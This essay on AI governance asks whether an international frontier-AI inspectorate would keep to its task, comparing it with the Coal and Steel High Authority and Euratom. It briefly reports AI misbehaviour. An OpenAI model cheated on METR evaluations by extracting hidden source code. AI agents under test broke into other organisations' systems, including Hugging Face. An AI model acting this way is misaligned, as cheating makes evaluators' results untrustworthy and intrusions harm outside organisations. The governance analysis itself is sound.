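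The High Authority dealt with hundreds of firms, whereas Belfield's threshold would cover five to ten. West Germany was the Community's largest producer, with about half of its coal output and a little under two-fifths of its steel. The United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, and most frontier developers have their headquarters there.

An AI company could move a trained model abroad to escape a fine, which a coal company could not do with a coal seam. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored at two bytes each, would take about 27 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second link. The next training run is harder to move because it needs tens of thousands of chips and a large power supply. Still, a company that owns or rents data centres in several countries can start the run in another country without building anything. An order to halt would therefore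 have to bind the company wherever its model and chips were, because closing one data centre would achieve little.

### How the High Authority reached firms

The High Authority took its income directly from the firms. In January 1953 it began charging them 0.3 percent of the average value of their output, and by July it had raised the rate to 0.9 percent, close to the treaty's ceiling. It could add up to 5 percent for each quarter that a firm paid late. It did not have to ask governments for money every year, and it could borrow against this income. In 1954 it borrowed $100 million from the US government and lent it to firms.

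Its price rules also applied directly to firms, which had to publish price lists and could not charge comparable buyers different prices. The High Authority could fine a firm that broke these rules up to twice the value of the sales concerned, and up to four times that value for a repeat offence. Its inspectors had the same rights of entry as each country's own tax officials. National authorities had to collect the fines without reopening the case, and only the Community's Court of Justice could suspend collection.

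Firms evaded the price lists anyway. When demand for steel weakened in 1953, many mills sold below their published prices, and in January 1954 the High Authority let them deviate by an average of 2.5 percent. The French and Italian governments challenged this concession before the Court, which struck it down that December because the treaty required firms to publish the prices they actually charged. Two associations of Italian steelmakers also brought cases.

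The High Authority was weaker when it needed the ministers' consent. By 1959 unsold coal was piling up at the pits, and the High Authority asked the ministers to declare a manifest crisis so that it could impose production quotas. Approval normally required a majority of the six member states, including at least one that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel by value. Only France and Germany produced that much, so they could block a proposal together but not alone, and both opposed the quotas.

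The reference body could copy much of this. Its members could let it fine companies, as the EU's AI Act already allows, but they would have to choose the right basis for the fine. Under the High Authority's 1 percent rule for false information, a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $40 billion would pay $400 million. That is little more than a third of the $1.1 billion that Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading training run of 2026, and a company that expected the run to put it ahead of its rivals might gladly pay it. A fine of twice the value of the run, modelled on the High Authority's price rules, would be $2.2 billion.

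A levy would be riskier than it was in coal and steel. If ten companies paid equal shares, one company's refusal to pay would cost the body a tenth of its income, and the American companies together could cut off most of it.

The body's orders would also bind American companies only to the extent that Congress made them enforceable in American courts. When Congress put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in 1998, it let international inspectors into private chemical plants but allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. A similar exception for frontier AI could cover most of what inspectors wanted to see. The body might then have real authority over developers in France or Canada, but its authority in the United States, which has the most developers, would be limited to what the president was willing to accept.

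### What firms gain from one rulebook

In a 1997 article, the political scientists Alec Stone Sweet and Wayne Sandholtz explained how firms push authority from national governments to supranational bodies. Differences between national rules impose costs on companies that trade across borders, but not on those that sell only at home, so the companies that trade abroad press governments for common rules. Once governments adopt some, trade grows and more companies have a stake in the rules. Disputes over what the rules mean then lead courts and officials to make more. On this account, integration should go furthest in the sectors with the most cross-border trade.

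Political spillover also depends on firms organising at the new level. Schmitter gives a central role to the associations that form there. In his account, they ally with the joint institution's officials, though he also expects some groups to mobilise against integration.

The steelmakers of the 1950s disliked the High Authority but learned to work through it. The French steel association had fought the treaty before ratification. After the market opened, the steel federations of the six member states formed a club and the coal producers formed a joint committee, often to resist the High Authority. In 1953 steelmakers from several member states agreed on minimum prices for exports outside the Community. But the steel industry also supplied members for the Consultative Committee and took its grievances to the Community's Court.

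AI developers sell in most of the world, so they should feel this pressure too, but the amounts at stake may be small. If meeting one country's rules cost $2 million (again an invented figure), meeting twelve separate sets would cost $24 million. A common rulebook would save $22 million, or 2 percent of the cost of a $1.1 billion training run. That saving would matter far more to a company with fifty employees, but such a company trains nothing above the threshold, so the reference body would have no rules for it. A frontier developer would care more about delay, if regulators had to approve models before release and the slowest of the twelve held up a worldwide launch.

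Because there are so few companies, they also lobby differently. An ordinary steel mill needed its association to get a minister's attention, whereas the head of a frontier developer can talk to the president of the United States. Rosamond quotes Haas's late view that self-interested groups "will choose whatever means are made available by the prevailing democratic order", and for American AI companies those means are mostly in Washington.

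### What AI companies asked for in 2026

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the prospect of AI systems taking over AI research. They argued that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing such research. Much as Haas would have expected, they wanted a joint solution to a problem that no company or country could solve alone. But they did not say who should control the tools, or whether anyone should be able to use them against a company that objected.

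Their comments show how little they had agreed on. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. John Schulman, chief scientist at the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing them voluntarily before the government got involved. OpenAI responded that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

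OpenAI's leaders had once been more specific. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would probably need something like the nuclear agency. Above some threshold of capability or computing power, an international authority would inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would leave matters such as what an AI may say to individual countries. This is close to the reference body, and it shows that a company can want such a body while insisting that it stay narrow. But this was easier to propose in 2023, when the restrictions would have applied to models that nobody had built.

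In September 2026 Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), went further than the July statement. The chief executive of Anthropic wanted the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models, partly because of that summer's incidents with AI agents. He proposed three steps:

- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices.
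- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step and called on governments to require it of other companies. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. The third step is between governments and does not require a new agency. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied that Amodei was right but that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back a release would not affect the training runs that the reference body would register.

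Critics pointed to the interests behind the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was driving companies towards dangerous choices but asked whether the industry should regulate itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A common speed limit does suit the company in front, although that company would also give up the most by slowing down alone. Neither government that would have to act welcomed the plan. The newsletter writer Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump refused to slow down and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

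On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their frontier models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which might later become law. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it creates no common government-appointed auditor and sets no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose who audits it, and nobody else can order it to act on the findings.

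Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies are among the five that own 71 percent of AI computing capacity, so the reference body's inspectors would spend much of their time in buildings owned by firms outside the accord.

The regular meetings are the part of the accord most like Haas's steel federations. Here, though, the companies organised before any joint authority existed. If governments later created one, the group would be ready to supply experts and draft standards. It might equally persuade governments that they didn't need an authority.

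By November Anthropic had begun to work with the evaluators. But *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that autumn, found that companies were not giving the full access they had promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. The coal and steel treaty dealt with this by forbidding the High Authority to disclose firms' costs or business relations. A leak would do more damage to an AI company than to a mill, because a rival would get the product itself rather than embarrassing details about costs. Companies would be even more reluctant to admit inspectors from an international body, especially one that included China.

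### When slowing down looks like a cartel

Private ownership creates a functional link of its own. Competing companies that agree to restrict what they produce normally count as a cartel. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support, and competition law is the obvious obstacle.

An American exemption would protect developers only in America. The European Commission can fine American companies for agreements that restrict competition in Europe, and other countries have similar laws. Developers that wanted to slow down together would therefore have reason to seek a single approval that was valid in several jurisdictions, which is the kind of demand that Stone Sweet and Sandholtz describe. The coal and steel treaty banned cartels and let the High Authority authorise certain exceptions. If the members of the reference body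 followed that example, the body would take on part of competition policy.

A smaller remedy would be for each competition authority to promise not to prosecute agreements that merely carry out the reference body's safety standards. The reference body would have to write those standards clearly enough for a competition lawyer to rely on them, but it would need no power over mergers or prices. This narrow solution would probably come first, as it did with steel price lists.

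### One rulebook, but in Washington

Demand for a single rulebook is easiest to see in the United States, where companies face different state laws. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, told a panel in December 2026 that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach". He warned that inconsistent rules cost small businesses most and could drive some services out of certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association had estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that was extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the association's own assumptions, as *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026)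 notes.

Opponents of state AI laws have struggled to persuade Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. Opponents had more success in the states. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving notice before any court ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

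Utah came closer to regulating frontier developers. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, proposed requiring companies that train models above 10^26 operations to report safety incidents, and the largest of them to publish safety plans as well. His bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). On the December panel, Fiefia said that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and that states should keep responsibility for fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. The reference body would divide responsibility for AI between itself and its members in much the same way.

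Companies disagree about how far a common rulebook should replace stricter local rules. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, outlined a federal law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself and a way to pace the whole frontier. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he wanted states to be able to set stricter rules than this law. He rejected a pause and supported coordination with China only if export controls continued. That condition makes it harder to create a body that includes both the US and China.

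After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November's elections, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began to rework the FRONTIER Act, a bill whose threshold is also 10^26 operations. Her version would override only weaker state laws and add audit and disclosure rules for AI that helps build its successors. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. National ministries would probably defend their jurisdictions against an international body too.

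By early December, pressure from companies had produced a voluntary accord and a fight over federal law. Washington had also moved to set up a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but a hotline gives nobody authority over a company. Even with a federal law, developers would face different rules in Europe and elsewhere, so they would still have a reason to seek an international rulebook. But such differences can also shrink without a higher authority taking over, as happened when Colorado weakened its own law.

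## Does fast change in AI capabilities widen a remit or break it?

The High Authority dealt with products that hardly changed. Coking coal was much the same in 1962 as in 1952, so the treaty's list of products stayed accurate. The reference body would use the compute threshold to decide which models to oversee, while developers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the threshold went out of date within a few years, members would have to change it, give the body new powers or accept that dangerous models fell outside its remit.

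### How fast the models improve

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace it grows eightfold in a year and 64-fold in two years, the time the six governments took to agree on through rates for rail freight.

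The measure held up fairly well in January, when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks and most results stayed within the old margins of error. Newer models are harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, than by any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR scored runs with cheating.

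*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress has been faster in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check an answer and developers can use the result for training.

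Companies' records of their own work give a second measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve finished models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that AI does far worse at real work than forecasts based on METR's chart predict, and that the gap is growing. He has a good case about the length of tasks, but even in OpenAI's records the success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is fast compared with treaty-making.

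The most important measure for an AI body is how much AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines this for one company. Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that using AI in research could account for about 80 percent of the acceleration. These figures are hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says its own staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to interpret much of that evidence.

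### The same ability from fewer chips

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that opposes building superintelligence, have drafted a treaty to prevent it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, a 27-fold drop.

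If AI-assisted research raised the yearly gain to sixfold, which is an assumption rather than an estimate, the factor would be 216 and the requirement about 4.6 × 10^23. The table shows what this would mean for someone hiding a 90-day run. It uses H100 chips throughout, at 1.5 kilowatts each and about $500,000 for sixteen, the price Scher and colleagues give.

| | Operations | Chips needed | Price of the chips | Power |
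|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 | 32,000 | $1 billion | 48 megawatts |
| In three years, threefold yearly gain | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | $37 million | 1.8 megawatts |
| In three years, sixfold yearly gain | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $5 million | 0.2 megawatts |

An electricity company would notice a new customer that drew 48 megawatts but probably not one that drew 0.2. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the smuggled chips already in China could supply about twenty hidden runs today, about 550 in the second case and more than 4,000 in the third.

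The threefold figure is an average for language models in general, and the computing power needed for one dangerous skill could fall faster or more slowly. Progress also comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress. In 2025, strong models were already falling below a threshold of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirty-third of the threshold.

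If members followed Belfield's advice and let the threshold rise to 10^27 over the same three years, then at the threefold rate a model trained with 270 times less compute than the new threshold would have the ability that worried them at the start. Members would have to decide whether the body exists to watch the leading developers or to watch for particular dangers. Watching the leaders could keep the body small, but dangerous models could become common below its threshold. To watch for those dangers, it would have to keep lowering the threshold.

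### Lower thresholds and new tests

Scher and colleagues' draft shows how low the threshold could fall under the second choice. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require advance approval for those above 10^22, one ten-thousandth of Belfield's threshold. Sixteen H100s could do a run of 10^22 operations in about a week. Any larger cluster would have to be in a monitored facility, so the rules would cover a university department with three ordinary AI servers in one building.

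Most of this growth would add sites to inspect but no new subjects to regulate. Inspectors at a university and at OpenAI's data centre would both check whether anybody was training a model above the limit.

Very low limits would bring two complications, however. First, Scher and colleagues would let the treaty's technical staff exempt medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other work they judged safe. With a threshold of 10^26, hardly any hospital supplier would need an exemption. If the limit were a hundred times lower, officials might have to decide which products count as medical, and health ministries would have a reason to complain. Even then, the body would only be granting exemptions, which is much less than regulating medicine. Second, Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres, and their draft allows gentler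 checks for sensitive sites.

Members could instead register models by what they can do. That would need a permanent laboratory, because models soon outgrow any fixed set of tasks, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests. It would also mean testing unregistered models, since their developers might not know what the models could do. Members would probably have to let the body demand access to any model it suspected, which would be build-up.

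A more serious change would come if models already in use could do much of the work of AI research. Monitoring training runs would not be enough, since a company could use an old model to find cheaper ways of training new ones. Scher and colleagues say governments would have to control how people run such models as well as how they train them, and that this would be more invasive. In August 2025 they thought existing models didn't obviously have this research ability. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that judgement is out of date.

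If the body's remit spread from training into ordinary use, it would most likely do so through control over running models, because the same chips can run a model that answers a bank's questions in the morning and one that designs experiments at night. But the body could begin with the clusters that developers use for their own research, which are few and easy to identify. It would need to look at customers' clusters only if developers started to hide research there.

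If members did none of this, the body would slowly lose control. At the threefold rate, a single H100 running for 90 days could reach today's threshold ability after about nine and a half years, or after about six at the sixfold rate, if the trend continued. A forecast that far ahead is unreliable, but Scher and colleagues similarly conclude that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

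### Regulating the research itself

To avoid that outcome, Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that makes training cheaper. Their proposed treaty covers new methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly cut the computing power they need, and methods for spreading a training run over many unmonitored sites. It also covers the design of more efficient AI chips and advances in making them. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

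A division of the treaty's technical body would sort restricted work into controlled and prohibited research. States would have to monitor controlled research and share it with the division, and stop all prohibited research, including funding, publishing or teaching it. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from prohibited research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

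If a body that registered training runs acquired these powers, that would be spillover in Schmitter's sense. It would have gained binding authority over university research, scientific publishing and chip design because its original task was failing. This functional link is stronger than any between AI oversight and medicine or banking.

The link depends on what members want the body to achieve, as it does for DNA screening. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress, possibly for decades, so a training method that needs less computing power defeats their purpose even if everyone knows about it. The reference body only has to find and test dangerous models. It could ask developers to report, with each registered run, how much less computing power they now need to match last year's models, and members could revise the threshold every year. This would miss discoveries by people the body didn't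 know about, but it would work for a while, and for longer at the threefold rate than at the sixfold.

The precedents in the draft also suggest that governments would look for a smaller arrangement. Scher and colleagues cite the 1946 American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed to limit their own genetic experiments. The law was national and the Asilomar limits were voluntary, and neither gave an international body authority over research. Scher and colleagues also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

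They also propose a way to keep rules up to date that raises the body's level of authority. In an emergency, its director-general could immediately change a threshold or the boundary of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and each could veto any decision. Members reluctant to give a permanent body more power might still accept this, because they could let any change expire.

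### When change comes too fast

Schmitter's theory has two ideas about how members would respond to such problems. The first is that crises drive integration, because they force members to reconsider a body's remit and, under the right conditions, lead them to enlarge it.

The other is what Schmitter calls the "hypothesis of curvilinearity". More trade and contact make governments more willing to integrate, but only up to a point. When changes are so fast and large that they overload the channels officials use, or no longer fit the categories officials think in, governments react defensively. Schmitter drew this from his research on poorer countries, whose governments had little capacity to absorb even welcome change. It applies to AI by analogy, though a new inspectorate with a few hundred staff might have as little capacity.

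Fast progress in AI could plausibly make members defensive. Schmitter expects members to see the benefits as fair when their relative power changes little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States could pause for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. By that estimate, an order that halted an American training run for six months would erase the country's lead. The faster models improved, the more such a halt would matter and the more tempted the United States would be to leave, which Schmitter would call spill-back.

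The High Authority kept all its powers over coal, but they gave it less and less influence over energy as technological change moved the six countries from coal to oil. In 1950 coal met about three-quarters of their energy needs and oil about a tenth. By 1970 oil supplied more than half and coal less than a third. The Community's coal output fell from about 250 million tonnes in 1957 to about 170 million in 1970.

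Members did not extend the High Authority's remit to oil, although the crisis idea implies that they would. They had a strong reason to do so, since no coal policy could work for long if governments made separate decisions about coal's main competitor. But coal's decline helped some members and hurt others. Italy had little coal and wanted cheap oil for its industry, whereas Belgium and Germany had miners to protect. Oil and gas stayed under the Economic Community's general rules, and nuclear power stayed under Euratom.

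Member states did change the High Authority's powers over coal, in small steps. In 1960 they amended the treaty so that it could help pay to retrain miners who lost their jobs through lasting changes in the market. The next year the Court of Justice rejected an amendment that would have let the High Authority authorise cartels to cope with such changes. In 1965 the High Authority, with the unanimous agreement of ministers, allowed governments to subsidise their mines under its supervision, although the treaty banned subsidies. By then it was supervising national rescues more than a common market. Ministers had refused to declare a manifest crisis in coal in 1959, but the power to declare one remained in the treaty, and the Commission used it in 1980 to impose quotas on steel.

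Frontier training runs could lose importance as coal did. If most dangerous models came from small runs, or from new methods that need few chips, the reference body could have full authority over the largest runs but little influence over the danger. Countries with few chips would be in Italy's position, with reason to oppose a lower threshold because cheaper training would help them catch up. Coal declined over about twenty years, which gave members time for small repairs, but the threshold could lose most of its value in three years.

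### After the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The best known case was the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incidents were alarming and involved the kind of model that the reference body would oversee. But no joint institution existed at the time, so they can show only where governments turn without one, not whether such an institution would have failed.

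American authorities used their own powers. An official of the Federal Trade Commission, the country's competition and consumer regulator, confirmed to Reuters in September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so the attack can't have caused it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI over the attack. Either inquiry could lead to stricter rules for American companies without giving other governments a say in them.

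The most important international response was between the United States and China. Their officials discussed AI during consultations on trade and the economy, China Daily reported on 21 September (*Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). A few days later, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The dialogue covers benefits as well as risks, and the agreement includes a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

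In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, set out his aims for the next round of US-China talks in Shenzhen. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists them as preventing misunderstandings, exchanging methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. In the same speech, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*, he described a council to negotiate tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and another for investment. Because the same officials handle all these subjects, they could trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, which a single-subject body could not do. Hoffmann would doubt that such deals could cover the most sensitive questions.

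The leaders met in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18–19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. In two months the dialogue had therefore expanded from model testing to the use of AI in war, but it had no authority. At the summit Trump also said that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

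Companies made their own commitments, including the voluntary White House accord. At OpenAI, documented work on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September, fastest after the July attack. OpenAI also wants governments to require developers to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research. The reference body could take on that duty without adding a new subject to its remit.

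METR's assessment is an example of outside evaluation that depends on a company's consent. METR could publish its broad conclusions and say whether the redactions affected them, but outsiders could not check most of the best evidence. An inspectorate bound to secrecy, as the High Authority was, could also act on what it saw.

These months offer some support for both of Schmitter's ideas. Governments looked for new arrangements after the incidents, as the crisis idea predicts, but they chose ones that gave away no authority. Trump's refusal fits the idea that fast change makes governments defensive, but it fits at least as well with his wish to keep an American lead, which he would probably have at any pace of change. The same events pushed some members of Congress the other way. According to VOA, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded to a warning from Meta's chief AI officer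 by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

Schmitter warns that his model predicts the start of integration poorly, because chance and outside events matter most then. He also expects governments to be cautious in the first rounds, when they trust each other least. The dialogue between the American and Chinese governments was little more than two months old by early December.

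## Have other technical agencies kept to their original tasks?

No government has agreed to anything like the reference body, but states have set up many agencies with narrow technical jobs. Schmitter expects most of them to stay encapsulated, that is, to keep to their original tasks. He thinks, without giving a count, that hundreds and perhaps thousands of organisations already work this way, and that one breaks out of its "capsule" only in exceptional circumstances. He reasons that governments look for the smallest arrangement that meets their common goals and then try to seal it off.

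Besides unequal gains and trouble in neighbouring fields, he says a sealed agency can be disturbed by events outside the group and by closer contact, which can make members more sensitive to how well their partners are doing. An agency with enough resources and flexible enough rules can cope with all of these without changing. On this account, an AI inspectorate that worked well would be less likely to spread to other tasks than one that struggled.

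### What Haas found outside Europe

Haas opened his 1961 article *International Integration* by asking whether Accra, Bangkok, Cairo or the United Nations could copy the methods of Brussels and Luxembourg. He doubted it. In a passage that Ruggie and colleagues quote, he wrote that integration elsewhere would "obey impulses peculiar to" each region and would reveal no universal "law of integration".

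Haas described three ways governments settle their differences. They can accept whatever the least willing member will tolerate, or they can split the difference. Occasionally they redefine the problem so that everyone gains, which he called upgrading the common interest. This third way usually gives the joint institution more to do, and Haas thought it came most easily to western Europe's industrial, pluralist societies, whose main parties held similar beliefs.

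Haas set out the conditions more fully later in the 1960s, in his part of an encyclopedia article also called *International Integration*. Organisations whose members differ greatly in power, wealth and political institutions rarely work smoothly. The members' elites must have parallel goals, though they need not agree on ultimate aims. It also helps if these elites recruit widely, avoid rigid ideology and want to placate dissenters.

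Haas thought that tasks were most likely to expand if they were closely tied to people's welfare and precise at the start, but impossible to complete without new powers. Uniform road signs would be precise but too trivial to expand. Joint defence was important enough, but it had spread less than common markets had.

By these standards a frontier-AI body would be a poor candidate, above all if it included both the United States and China, because its task lies closer to defence than to welfare. Haas thought, however, that a sudden awareness of common danger could push even a mixed group of states into supranational integration, though his examples are not encouraging. The members of the Organization of American States had agreed on joint action only when they faced an obvious military threat, and the organization had not become supranational. NATO's members created joint commands because of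 the Korean War, but by the early 1960s their military integration had gone little further.

Haas's main test of a global agency was *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964), his study of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The ILO, founded in 1919, drafts conventions on working conditions, which countries may ratify. If interest groups could widen an agency's work anywhere outside Europe, they should have done so at the ILO, because unions and employers vote at its annual conference. Each country sends two government delegates, one employer and one worker. The ILO's subject was also close to the concerns that had brought European unions and firms into the coal and steel institutions.

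Haas coded more than forty years of labour conventions and found few of the effects that his theory predicted, according to the introduction that Ruggie and three co-authors wrote for the reissue of *Beyond the nation state* (Ruggie, 2008). Ruggie and his co-authors explain that governments, employers and unions had no common set of interests or beliefs, and so could agree on little beyond neutral technical services. That left the director and staff of the International Labour Organization with limited room to lead. They helped build a meaningful body of labour law, but governments remained free to decide which parts of it to accept. Giving AI companies or civil society groups formal seats in a new agency would therefore not guarantee political spillover.

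Wolfram Hanrieder, who wrote another part of the encyclopedia article, saw the same pattern in the Universal Postal Union and other specialised UN agencies. Because their work was technical, it stayed largely clear of political disputes but gave them little influence over the subjects governments cared about most. Work on frontier AI would not stay clear of political disputes.

### Euratom and a fuel that stopped being scarce

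The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is a closer comparison because it dealt with a strategic input that governments expected to be scarce. The six signed its treaty in 1957, on the same day as the treaty for the general common market. Haas attributed Euratom partly to the Coal and Steel Community's failure to resolve a fuel crisis. The Suez crisis of 1956 had shown how easily Europe could lose its Middle Eastern oil, and experts advising the governments proposed building 15 million kilowatts of nuclear capacity by 1967.

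Euratom's powers over nuclear materials were stronger than most of those in proposals for AI chips:

- A Supply Agency had first option on uranium and other nuclear materials produced in the Community, and the sole right to sign contracts for supplies from inside or outside it.
- The Community itself owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in civilian use, although firms could hold and consume them.
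- Inspectors could enter any relevant place at any time to check that firms were using materials as they had declared.
- If a firm broke the rules, the Commission could take back its materials or put it under outside administration for up to four months.

None of this covered material for military use, an exemption that mattered most to France.

These powers did not lead Euratom into electricity supply or industrial policy, though they might have. Uranium turned out to be plentiful and oil cheap, and the United States was willing to sell enriched uranium. The six fell far short of the 1967 target. Each of the larger countries preferred to support its own reactor builders, and France was also developing nuclear weapons. In 1961 de Gaulle refused a second term to Euratom's president, Étienne Hirsch, who had defended the institution's independence.

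With no shortage to manage, Euratom's Supply Agency let firms negotiate their own contracts and usually just signed them. The treaty called for the ministers to confirm or replace the supply rules after seven years. They did neither, and France argued that the rules had lapsed. In 1971 the Court of Justice ruled that they still applied. Euratom thus kept a legal monopoly on supply that had little practical effect.

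The same could happen to a body that relied on scarce chips. The chip supply is more concentrated than trade in nuclear goods, but if several countries learned to make enough advanced chips, control over sales would matter less. Members would then have little reason to give the body further powers based on that control.

Euratom eventually gained authority in a neighbouring field, reactor safety. Since 1959 it had set limits on the radiation that workers and the public could receive, while governments remained responsible for the safety of reactors. In 1998 the ministers approved Euratom's membership of an international convention on nuclear safety, but they attached a declaration that listed only a few of its articles as within Euratom's powers. The Commission challenged the declaration in court.

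In December 2002 the Court sided mostly with the Commission. It held that protecting people from radiation could not be artificially separated from making the sources of radiation safe. Euratom therefore also had some authority over the siting, design and operation of nuclear plants, but no power to license them.

Within weeks the Commission proposed binding safety rules, but several governments blocked them. The ministers adopted a weaker directive in 2009, which required every member to have a safety framework and a regulator separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. A directive on radioactive waste followed in 2011. After that year's Fukushima accident in Japan, the members strengthened the safety directive. National regulators still decide whether a reactor may run, but from 2017 they had to review one another's work on a chosen safety topic at least every six years.

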